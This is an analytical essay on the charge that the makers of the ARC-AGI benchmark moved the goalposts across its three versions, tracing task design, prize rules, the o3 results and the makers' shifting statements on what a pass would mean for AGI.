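# The moving-goalposts charge against successive versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark

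## What the charge says and what the tests ask

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of how well people and computer systems solve problems they have not seen before. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the original test in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions. It also verifies scores and runs a yearly competition. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the tests' makers define as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Others define it as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. The foundation rejects that definition in its overview of the tests, *ARC-AGI Series*, arguing that developers can "buy" skill at particular tasks with enough training data.

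When AI systems come to score highly on one version of ARC-AGI, its makers release a harder one and say that AGI has not arrived. Critics call this moving the goalposts, and some add that no result could ever count as AGI on these terms. The makers answer that each version measures the "residual gap", their name for what people still do easily and AI systems do not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version, calls this gap "definitionally a moving target".

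By late 2026, little of the gap remained on the existing tests. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under one of two test set-ups. The benchmark's makers wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that they were "not claiming that it is AGI". In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, above 95% on all three versions.

### A grid puzzle, worked through

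ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share a format. Each task gives the solver a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each made up of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then has to construct the output grid for a test input. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, each cell holds one of ten colours, and the solver has two attempts at each test input (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). An answer counts only if its size and every cell are correct.

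ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example with grids two cells wide and two high. Each number stands for a colour, 0 is the background, and the slash separates the upper row from the lower.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Every demonstration input has one coloured cell, and that colour fills the output grid. Applying the same rule to the test input gives 8 8 / 8 8. Colour 8 appears in none of the demonstrations, and no demonstration input has its coloured cell in the bottom right corner, so a program that stored the three outputs and returned the closest one would get this wrong.

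Real tasks use larger grids and less obvious rules, and the makers try to give each task its own rule so that nobody can prepare for it. They also limit the prior knowledge a solver needs to "Core Knowledge", which includes the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting. Children typically have these ideas before the age of four. Tasks require no language or facts about the world.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks require more reasoning within the same format. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In another, the grid contains coloured rectangles with holes, and a shape elsewhere in the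 grid takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks also take people longer than ARC-AGI-1 tasks do. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) described ARC-AGI-2 as harder for AI with "the same relative ease for humans". But the makers later reported average human times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives a lower average of 2.7 minutes for the newer tasks, still about five times the ARC-AGI-1 figure. At least two members of the public solved each task in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets within two attempts, which shows that people can solve them.

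### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzle with a small turn-based game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. Depending on the game, a move means pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the previous move or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. At release, the makers told AI models only "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and, in a few words, how to reply. The player has to experiment, watch what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. A grid task shows the solver all the evidence at once, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to use moves to gather it. The makers score a system by how many moves it needs compared with people.

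All three versions have public tasks. The makers also keep two sets unpublished. They test commercial models on the semi-private set through the companies' own servers, which carries some risk of a leak. They use the private set only in the offline competition.

The makers describe the purpose of each version in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

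| Version | Release | Format | Makers' stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | To serve as an "AGI yardstick" that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | To stress-test AI reasoning systems, give a useful signal of progress towards AGI and inspire new research |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | Interactive games without instructions | To measure "agentic intelligence": exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning |

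The word "yardstick" needs care because the makers' description of ARC-AGI-1 is poor evidence of what Chollet promised in 2019. The description covers events of December 2024, so they wrote it, at least in its present form, after AI systems had begun to do well. The table will probably gain a fourth row soon, since *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

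### Four things that can move

To move the goalposts is to change what counts as success after someone has met, or nearly met, the earlier standard. The accusation covers several different acts, and they are not equally bad. Whoever runs a test can change

- the test itself, meaning the tasks;
- the pass mark;
- the conditions of testing, such as the time, money, tools and information that a candidate may use;
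- the conclusion that they draw from a pass.

A driving test has all four. The learner drives a set route, may make only so many mistakes, and gets no help from a passenger. A learner who passes gets a licence because a pass is supposed to show that they can drive safely.

Suppose driving examiners notice that learners rehearse the test route until they know every junction, so they announce that they will use a new one from January. This change is fair because everyone hears of it in time and people who passed on the old route keep their licences. Now suppose an examiner promises a learner a licence for passing, but when the learner drives the old route perfectly, the examiner says it only ever showed whether someone could drive that route. The tasks, permitted mistakes and conditions stayed the same. Only because somebody passed has the examiner stopped accepting a pass as evidence that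 a person can drive.

Two complications matter for ARC-AGI. First, a driving examiner may have good grounds for doubting a particular pass, such as evidence that the learner had memorised the route. The examiner can then reasonably withdraw the conclusion, but should produce the evidence and admit that the test was weaker than advertised. Second, the driving school may never have promised a licence. If it always described the route as practice for the real exam, a learner who passes can't complain about not getting one. Whether it is fair to change the conclusion therefore depends largely on what the examiners said beforehand, and on whether they have learned anything since apart from the result.

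Nobody disputes that the ARC-AGI test has changed. Its makers have replaced it twice and announced each replacement. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3 was a bigger change because it added exploring and goal-setting, which the grid puzzles had not required.

The pass mark is harder to compare across versions. The competition's Grand Prize required 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and the same score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. On ARC-AGI-3, a percentage no longer means a share of tasks solved, so comparing 85% on the games with 85% on the earlier grid tests would reveal very little. The makers score each level by squaring the ratio of the human baseline's moves to the system's, so a system that takes twice as many moves earns 25% for that level. They count the test as beaten when a system matches human efficiency on average across the private games.

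The same method can pass or fail depending on the test conditions. In the 2024 competition, entries ran offline on a single graphics processor for less than 12 hours, using roughly $10 of computing. A separate public leaderboard allowed internet access and up to $10,000. Chollet and colleagues noted in their report on that year that a program which searches for answers can always score higher with more computing, so a score describes a method at a given budget. They estimated that one existing method could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it wrote and checked about 100 million programs for each task, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. Whether that would count as beating the test depends on whether the rules limit cost. On ARC-AGI-3, the condition that matters most is the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%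 with a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With the makers' standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, its best score was 62.7%.

The charge has the most force when it concerns the conclusion drawn from a score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, written while the test was still in development, stated that there would be no AGI until AI had closed its gap with human intelligence. After GPT-6 Astra nearly closed the gap on that test, its makers said they had made clear at the launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI. These statements are compatible, because passing the test could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But a reader who hears for years that failing a test shows the absence of AGI, and who sees the test called a yardstick for AGI, could understandably expect a pass to show its presence. Whether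 the makers encouraged that expectation depends on what they wrote and when.

Critics of AI sceptics were making a version of this complaint long before ARC-AGI. Known as the "AI effect", it holds that whatever machines learn to do stops counting as intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. Many people considered it a mark of high intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. After that, it became common to say that the machine had only searched through moves very fast. This change can be seen as bad faith, or as people learning that a machine can master chess without being able to do much else. In his 2019 paper, Chollet took the second view and distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills.

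The AI effect is hard to blame on anyone, because it describes a drift in what many people would say, few of whom committed to a position in advance. The ARC-AGI case is easier to check because a small group made the tests, offered money for specified scores, and published statements, most of them dated, about what a solution would mean.

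## What the makers said a solution would mean, 2019 to late 2024

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as "the efficiency with which a learning system turns experience and priors into skill" at tasks that are new to it. Priors are the knowledge built into a system before it starts, whether by evolution or by a programmer. Experience is the practice or data it gets afterwards. If two systems start with similar priors and reach the same skill across the same range of tasks, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

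The grid puzzles fit this definition fairly directly. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that a task's demonstrations are the experience and its hidden rule is the skill. Every solver sees the same few demonstrations, and Chollet tried to equalize priors by relying only on Core Knowledge. If he succeeded, a higher score should mean more intelligence in his sense. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, points out that his definition doesn't settle whether solving tasks on request is all that AGI requires. It also warns that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

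### Chollet's claims for a solver

The 2019 paper briefly describes what a human-level solver of ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the test's original name) could do. People could give it a new task by showing it a handful of examples, and it could do many things that normally take human-level "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Because it would start from the same priors as people, its scope would be "close to that of human cognition".

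Such a system would be close to what the makers now call AGI. Chollet warned that his claims were "highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect". He compared them with the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress in other abilities, and he expected work on ARC to settle the matter soon. If a system matches people on ARC but lacks the wider abilities, his prediction has failed, and he ought to say that he was wrong about what ARC measures.

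His main evidence was that people who do well on intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks. Yet earlier in the same paper he had explained why this kind of reasoning can fail for machines. A person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, but a chess program need not have any. The same could be true of a program that solves grid puzzles. Chollet wrote that skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. He designed ARC to be a test of that kind, which gives critics one of their better arguments, because ARC was meant to avoid the flaw that let researchers dismiss chess as a test of intelligence.

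How much a perfect score would prove depends on which page of the paper one reads. Chollet distinguished three levels of generalization, the ability to handle new situations:

- Local generalization covers new cases of a familiar task, such as recognising cats in photographs the system has not seen.
- Broad generalization covers unforeseen situations within one area of activity. A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen would have it.
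- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks in many areas. Chollet reserved the term "general intelligence" for this level.

He wrote that ARC aims at broad generalization rather than the other two, so even a perfect score would fall one level short of general intelligence. But he also introduced ARC as a benchmark for general intelligence as the paper defines it, and wrote in the abstract that it allows "fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans". These passages are hard to reconcile, and both sides of the later dispute can accurately quote the paper in their support.

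Chollet called the test "a work in progress, not a definitive solution" and listed five weaknesses. Nobody had shown that a high score predicts success at anything else. He had not measured how much generalization the tasks require. With only 1,000 tasks, some might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. Marking each answer only as right or wrong threw away information, and the tasks might not capture innate human knowledge correctly. Some of these doubts remained in 2026, when the study *PotARCin* examined whether high scores on ARC-AGI-1 reflect the competence that the test was meant to measure.

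In 2019, Chollet proposed holding competitions that would expose shortcuts, and continuing to add tasks. He also suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and receive feedback, with a score based on how much feedback it needed. He further suggested training a system on one video game and measuring how quickly it learned variants that its developers had never seen. The feedback and video game proposals both resemble ARC-AGI-3, which came out more than six years later, so the makers had thought of interactive testing before AI systems beat the grid puzzles.

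Chollet promised to address shortcuts by adding more tasks, and more varied ones, but he did not say they would be harder. Harder tasks would raise the standard for passing, while new tasks of the same difficulty only keep developers from preparing for the test. Chollet's paper includes rising difficulty only as part of an alternative design, in which a "teacher" program would keep inventing tasks to challenge its "student" programs.

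### The 2020 competition and the plan for a second version

Chollet held the first public competition in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, with $20,000 in prizes. The winning entry solved about 20% of the private tasks by program search. This method combines simple operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object, into many candidate programs. It keeps those that turn every demonstration input into the right output, then runs them on the test input.

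The pooled results made the test look less robust than the winning score of 20% did. Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team, mostly by brute-force search, which means trying huge numbers of programs without much insight into which will work. Pooling exaggerates what any one entry could do, because different teams solved different tasks. Still, the 49% figure suggests that a big enough computer could solve about half the test with little of the reasoning that Chollet wanted to measure.

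The makers' public accounts of this weakness varied. On 11 June 2024, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that the 2020 contest had taught him "there is no obvious shortcut". Three months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) stated that brute force could solve at least half of ARC-AGI with "zero AI". The two statements are compatible, since the search was too slow to win under contest rules, but the second makes the test look much weaker. The makers published the second statement before OpenAI's o3 model did well in December 2024, so they did not invent the criticism to explain away that result.

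Chollet and colleagues date the start of work on ARC-AGI-2 to late 2021. They wrote this years later, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but a public page by Lab42, a Swiss AI lab, also describes a project called "ARC 2" that the lab was hosting with Chollet. The page, *What is ARC?*, treats 2023 as the current year. It explains that ARC had reused some types of task, such as filling in the missing patch of a pattern. ARC 2 would be larger, would use no type twice, and would collect its tasks from the public. Lab42 and Chollet planned to hold a yearly competition until a system solved over 90% of the private tasks.

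In 2024 Chollet was still speaking publicly about the plan, telling Patel that he wanted to release "an ARC 2.0 version later this year". In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, published in mid-2024, ARC Prize reported that the public tasks seemed easier than the hidden ones. The program that won in 2020 scored 39% on the public evaluation set but only 17% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize promised that a future version would even out the difficulty. The private tasks were also at risk of leaking, because the competitions from 2020 to 2024 had reused the same 100 tasks and given out roughly 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about their contents.

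The makers therefore came up with a second version at least a year before o3, not in response to it. They had announced a larger, more varied and better calibrated test, but had not said that it would be harder for people. ARC-AGI-2 tasks turned out to take people several times as long as those in the first version. In the June 2024 interview, Chollet had even told anyone who wanted to check models for memorisation by writing new puzzles, "Don't make the tasks difficult. Don't make them complex."

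### The terms of the Grand Prize

Chollet and Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize on the day of that interview, with a prize pool of just over $1 million. The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* reports that Chollet wanted to steer the field back towards AGI. He thought that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were drawing effort away from it. The Grand Prize had stricter terms than the public leaderboard that followed a few weeks later.

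| | Grand Prize, 2024 | Public leaderboard, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | None; the makers verified high scores |
| Tasks | Private set | Public evaluation set, with a check on the semi-private set |
| Reward | $500,000 at launch, $600,000 by autumn | No prize; up to $2,500 towards costs |
| Computing | One Nvidia P100 graphics processor for about 12 hours | No limit on computing, but a $10,000 limit on cost |
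| Internet and commercial models | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Publication | Winners had to make the solution public | Open-source code that others could run |

Knoop described 85% as the lower end of the human average. Chollet said average people had scored about 85%, but Patel replied that these were workers from Amazon's online job marketplace and doubted that they were typical. The makers had little human data of their own. Two people had scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, and there was no official baseline for a larger group. The 85% figure was a sensible target for a prize, but not an established measure of human-level performance.

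The limit on computing power kept out brute-force search, but the makers also defended it on principle. In September 2024 they wrote in ARC Prize's post on o1 that efficiency was "critical to the definition of AGI". Contestants knew well before o3 that a passing score would not win the prize if it was very expensive to achieve.

But the meaning of efficiency had shifted. Chollet's 2019 definition was about experience, meaning how many examples and how much practice a system needs. He mentioned computing and energy as other kinds of efficiency one could compare. By 2024 the makers were using the definition of AGI to justify a limit on computing. A system that learned from three examples but used thousands of processors would do well by the 2019 definition and badly under the 2024 limit.

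Knoop also told Patel that the makers would publish the best methods each year and hold the contest again "until we get 85%". If a company beat the test in private, he said, the money would stay on offer until someone published a solution that others could reproduce. These conditions determined when the contest would end, but not whether AGI had arrived.

Nobody won the Grand Prize in 2024, when the best eligible entry scored 53.5%, and the following year the makers moved the 85% target to ARC-AGI-2. Chollet had hinted at this in the interview when he said he wanted to let people try any model on the old private tasks after releasing the new version, which suggests the contest would no longer use them. But neither he nor Knoop said contestants would have to reach 85% on harder puzzles. The changes Knoop did mention would have helped contestants. He said the makers would increase the prize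 if ARC remained unsolved for another three months, and might allow more computing if a closed model scored above 50%.

### Sufficient, necessary or a step

From 2019 to late 2024, the makers never said outright that a system that solved ARC-AGI would be AGI. They came closest in their advertising. On its home page in autumn 2024, ARC Prize called the test "the only formal benchmark of AGI", defined AGI as "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems", and said that the makers turn definitions into benchmarks. A visitor could reasonably conclude that a system that passed the benchmark would meet the definition.

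This went well beyond the 2019 paper, in which Chollet called ARC "merely one attempt" at a benchmark of human-like general intelligence. The name had also grown, from "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus" in 2019 to "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence" on the home page.

Taken literally, the home page's definition of AGI required more than the test could show. Each grid puzzle has a fixed correct answer, so solving the puzzles is no evidence that a system can handle open-ended problems. Chollet had criticised the format in 2019 as "overly close-ended". The definition required a system to learn new skills efficiently, but not to learn every skill a human can or to match human efficiency. The makers have since added both requirements, a change in what counts as AGI that is easier to miss than a new set of puzzles.

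The organisers also overstated what a pass would show about learning. Greg Kamradt, who helped run the 2024 competition, wrote in an undated essay about it, *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, that a system which solved ARC-AGI would have had "no choice but to learn a new combination of skills". A brute-force search can solve tasks without learning in this way, and the makers themselves said that it could solve half of them.

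The makers were much more willing to treat a solution as necessary for AGI. In the launch announcement, they called it "on the critical path towards AGI". Chollet argued to Patel that if LLMs could write even simple new programs, they could solve ARC. When Patel asked how an employer could tell that a remote programmer was really an LLM, Chollet suggested sending the programmer an ARC puzzle. In September, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, scored 18% on the semi-private set. The makers published the result on a page headed "AGI remains unsolved".

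Looking back after six months, ARC Prize described the competition as an experiment "to test an idea: are new ideas needed for AGI?" An experiment must allow for either answer, so if a larger LLM of the existing kind had passed, the makers would have had to accept that AGI might not need new ideas, or admit that their test couldn't answer the question.

Chollet usually described a solution as a step toward AGI. Patel asked him twice whether a score of 80% within a year would mean that AI was on track for AGI. The first time, Chollet said he would want to know how the model had done it, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles might still be relying on memory. The second time, he answered, "Quite possibly, yes", but added that the training should not include material designed to anticipate the test. This condition was fair and he set it in advance, but it is difficult to check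 when a company keeps its training data secret.

Near the end of the interview, Chollet considered the best case, a system that had learned only core knowledge and had not relied on brute force. "I don't think it's necessarily going to be in and of itself AGI," he said, though it would probably be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI". He expected it to let people program computers by example, as he had predicted in 2019, but this time he didn't claim that its scope would approach that of human thought. He made this qualification about AGI six months before any system came close to passing, but the home page that autumn didn't include it.

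## The o3 result and the arrival of ARC-AGI-2, December 2024 to spring 2025

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A preview version had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. Earlier that month, ARC Prize had reported a best score of 53.6% on those tasks, and a score of 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

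Both runs used the same model but differed in the number of samples, or complete attempts, per task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the cheaper run used six samples per task and the expensive one used 1,024. Each sample used roughly 56,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the expensive run averaged about 57 million tokens per task. The system then apparently submitted the most common answer.

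The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It could handle images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat, and it had less computing power available for each task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium reasoning effort. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a score.

ARC-AGI-2 had already come out in March. ARC Prize (2025) estimated how the o3 preview would do on it from tasks that appear in both versions of the benchmark.

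| Model | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples | 75.7% | About 4% (estimate) |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | Up to 15–20% (estimate) |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |

The makers ranked the 75.7% run first on their public leaderboard because it had cost less than the $10,000 limit. But OpenAI never released the preview, so the makers had to estimate its cost using another model's price. The first published figure was $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, or about $17 a task, as Willison (2024) noted at the time in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. In March 2025 the makers switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and their estimate rose to $200 a task, or $20,000 for the 100 semi-private tasks. In December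 2025 they switched to the price of o3-pro, and the estimate for the same 100 tasks fell to $2,680. The run's estimated cost had therefore gone from within the limit to twice the limit and back within it, without any new run. The 87.5% run was far over the limit at any of these prices. By comparison, a person cost the makers about $5 a task.

### Whether o3 had an unfair advantage

OpenAI told ARC-AGI's makers that it had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. The makers marked the result "tuned" and wrote that they had not tested a version without this training, so they could not tell how much it had contributed to the score. Some people thought the training made the result unfair, because ARC-AGI is meant to measure how a system copes with unfamiliar problems and o3 had practised on ARC tasks. In the New Scientist article *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*,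 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result a very impressive leap, but said that practice on ARC problems would have made it easier to achieve, and that its full significance would stay unclear until someone reproduced it with open-source code.

This complaint counts against the charge of moving the goalposts. If part of o3's score came from practice, the benchmark's makers gave the model too much credit in December, and their refusal to call it AGI looks more justified.

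Training o3 on ARC-AGI's public training tasks was not cheating. The benchmark's makers publish those tasks for people to train on, and ARC Prize compares training on them to learning the symbols of arithmetic before an algebra exam. The leading entries in the 2024 competition had trained on much larger, artificially expanded versions of the same set. The complaint about o3's training is a stronger objection to the makers' comparison with earlier models. They presented o3's score as continuing a progression from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o, but nobody has reported that OpenAI prepared those models for the test in the same way.

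OpenAI said that it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data probably included some of the public tasks, which are widely available online. The model still scored 53%, about ten times GPT-4o's result, so direct training on the benchmark can't explain most of the improvement. It may explain some of the gap between 53% and 75.7%, but so may the released model's smaller computing budget and its tuning for chat, and the published results do not separate these effects.

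Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction in people and machines, raised a deeper objection in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), published the day after the announcement. The test had appealed to her, she wrote, because a solver was supposed to need little or no training on this kind of puzzle, only a few demonstrations of each rule, and little computing. The leading 2024 entries broke all three conditions by training on expanded puzzle sets, manufacturing extra demonstrations for each task, and generating large numbers of candidate answers. o3 had also trained on the puzzles and used huge amounts of computing, though it did not seem to need manufactured demonstrations.

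Mitchell also asked whether o3 had used the abstractions that people use. She recalled a neural network that learned to play the video game Breakout very well, then did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which moves to make for which pixels, without learning the concepts of a paddle or a ball. Likewise, o3 could produce a correct grid without using the abstraction behind the task. To check, researchers would have to change the tasks slightly, or test the same concept in another setting, and see whether o3 still succeeded.

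On this view, the makers needed to fix the rules for passing, which had never required the efficient learning that Chollet's 2019 paper valued. A system could substitute data and computing for that efficiency. The makers had a partial reply in ARC Prize's report, where Chollet wrote that o3's scores were not simply the result of "applying brute force compute", since nobody could have got them by spending more on GPT-4. Mitchell conceded that "brute force", which she had first used herself, was the wrong term, because the model generated its attempts intelligently. The makers also began to require a cost figure beside every score. But they had no answer yet to Mitchell's question about abstraction, and ARC-AGI-2 did not include the systematic variations on tasks that she asked for.

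### A breakthrough, but not AGI

On the day of the announcement, Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, "arguably approaching human-level performance in the ARC-AGI domain". Six months earlier he had told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting to something truly new. He believed o3 had shown this and said so, without changing this criterion.

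Chollet, however, argued that o3 was more than an LLM. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by a second model that judged them, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Mitchell quotes, thought o3 could be a single language model producing text in the ordinary way. If Lambert was right, a system much closer to an LLM than Chollet supposed had done what Chollet doubted LLMs could do. Chollet admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked, so his guess can't support his claim in the same post that its improvement "proves that architecture is everything".

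Chollet wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" and that he did not think o3 was AGI yet. His reasons were that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and that early tests suggested it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would score over 95% without training.

o3's failures on easy tasks are weaker evidence of a fundamental difference from human intelligence than they sound. Even with 1,024 samples, o3 missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks. But ARC Prize later gave 64.2% as the average human score on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, so the average person misses many more of them than o3 did. o3's mistakes would show a fundamental difference only if they fell on tasks that nearly everyone gets right. ARC Prize published three examples and invited readers to work out what the rest had in common. The prediction about ARC-AGI-2 held up for the version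 of o3 that OpenAI released, which scored about 3%. ARC Prize later estimated that the preview version would also score well under 30%.

Chollet added that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI", a point he said its makers had "repeated dozens of times this year". He had said something similar in June. But anyone who had relied on the home page, which described ARC-AGI as the "only formal benchmark of AGI", had reason to be surprised.

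The post also gave the makers' first stopping rule, a statement in advance of the result that would establish AGI. Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once it is "simply impossible" to make tasks that AI finds hard and "regular humans" find easy. The makers restated the rule twice within about three months. In January, ARC Prize (2025) announced that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap between people and AI "towards zero". By the launch of ARC-AGI-2 in March, the foundation had made this gap its definition for measuring AGI, and AGI would arrive when the makers could find no more tasks that were easy for people but hard for AI. The March wording is easier to apply because a failed search for such tasks can be observed, unlike the impossibility of making them.

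The timing of the rule invites suspicion. The benchmark's makers had gone five years without saying what would count as AGI, and they first did so on the day o3 passed 85% on their test, in terms that o3 did not meet. But the rule did not replace an easier one, because they had never promised that passing the test would be enough. Under the new rule, only the end of the series could establish AGI, not a score on any single version.

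### The post of 6 January 2025

Two and a half weeks after the announcement, Chollet went further, writing on Bluesky that people did not appreciate "how simple ARC-AGI-1 was" (quoted in Willison 2025). He said he had designed it as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, so a system that failed it had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar situations. Passing did show some fluid intelligence, he wrote, but it "says rather little about how intelligent your system is", or how close it is to human intelligence.

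What Chollet said about failing the test matches his earlier statements, but what he said about passing it does not. In 2019 he expected a human-level solver to have a scope close to that of human thought, and he offered the test as a fair way to compare AI systems with people. As late as June 2024, a clean solution would have been "a huge milestone". By January 2025, a pass meant only that a system had some of what the test measures.

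The January post can be reconciled with the claim about fair comparison. A maths exam that stops at long division can compare pupils fairly until they can all divide, but after that, full marks reveal little about who could learn algebra. Chollet and colleagues later listed this as a fault of ARC-AGI-1. People at the upper end of the intelligence range could solve over 97% of it without much effort, so it was too easy to measure their ability.

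That does not make the 2019 prediction about what a solver could do correct. Chollet had labelled it speculative, so he could easily have written that he had expected more from a solver and had been wrong. Instead he described the low bar as the original design. Of everything the makers published in these months, this comes closest to fitting the charge that they accepted a pass and then said the way it was achieved had never proved much.

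He did have reasons unrelated to o3 for lowering his opinion of the test. Brute-force search had solved about half the private tasks back in 2020. By December 2024, combining the answers of many low-compute competition entries could produce a score of 81% on the private set, though nobody took any of those programs for a general intelligence. A test that such a collection nearly passes can't be a good sign of human-like intelligence. But this evidence also counts against what the makers continued to claim for the test. At the March launch they described ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark to identify "the exact moment" when AI moved beyond pure memorization. If low-compute programs can score 81% together, a score of 75.7% doesn't show much about memorization unless one also knows how the system got it.

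The post claims that failing the test shows a near-total inability to solve new problems, but it does not define a passing score. If passing requires the 85% set for the Grand Prize, the average person, who scores 64.2%, would fail.

### How the makers built ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the grid format and the two attempts but changed the tasks. It removed every task solved in the 2020 contest from the evaluation sets, since brute force probably worked on those. Reviewers looked for pairs of tasks that one program could solve and broke them up. The new grids were generally larger and contained more objects and ideas.

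ARC-AGI-2 also includes tasks in which rules depend on each other. In one, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position depends on where the last one went, so the solver has to work through the steps to find the final grid. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.

The makers aimed some of this difficulty at AI reasoning systems. They had studied how these systems failed and designed tasks around the weaknesses they found. The systems would look for symmetry or mirroring, for example, but would not treat a shape as a symbol for something else. This part of the design can't date from 2021 or 2022, when the makers say the work began, because OpenAI's first reasoning model came out only in September 2024. The makers had planned a second version long before o3, and had begun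 testing tasks on people in November 2024, a month before o3 was announced. But they finished the test knowing what the new systems could do.

Searching for weaknesses is a sensible way to find a residual gap. But because the benchmark's makers had picked tasks that were hard for current systems and dropped those that people could not do, a launch score of 3% did not measure how far AI in general was from people. It showed that some tasks people could do were still hard for AI, which is all the stopping rule requires.

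The human testing for ARC-AGI-2 was much better than any done for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions of at most 34. Each person received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every task solved. The candidate tasks had 1,848 test inputs in total, and participants succeeded on 62% of 13,405 attempts. Their self-reported occupation, technical experience and puzzle skill had no clear relationship with their performance, which supports the makers' view that the tasks need no special knowledge.

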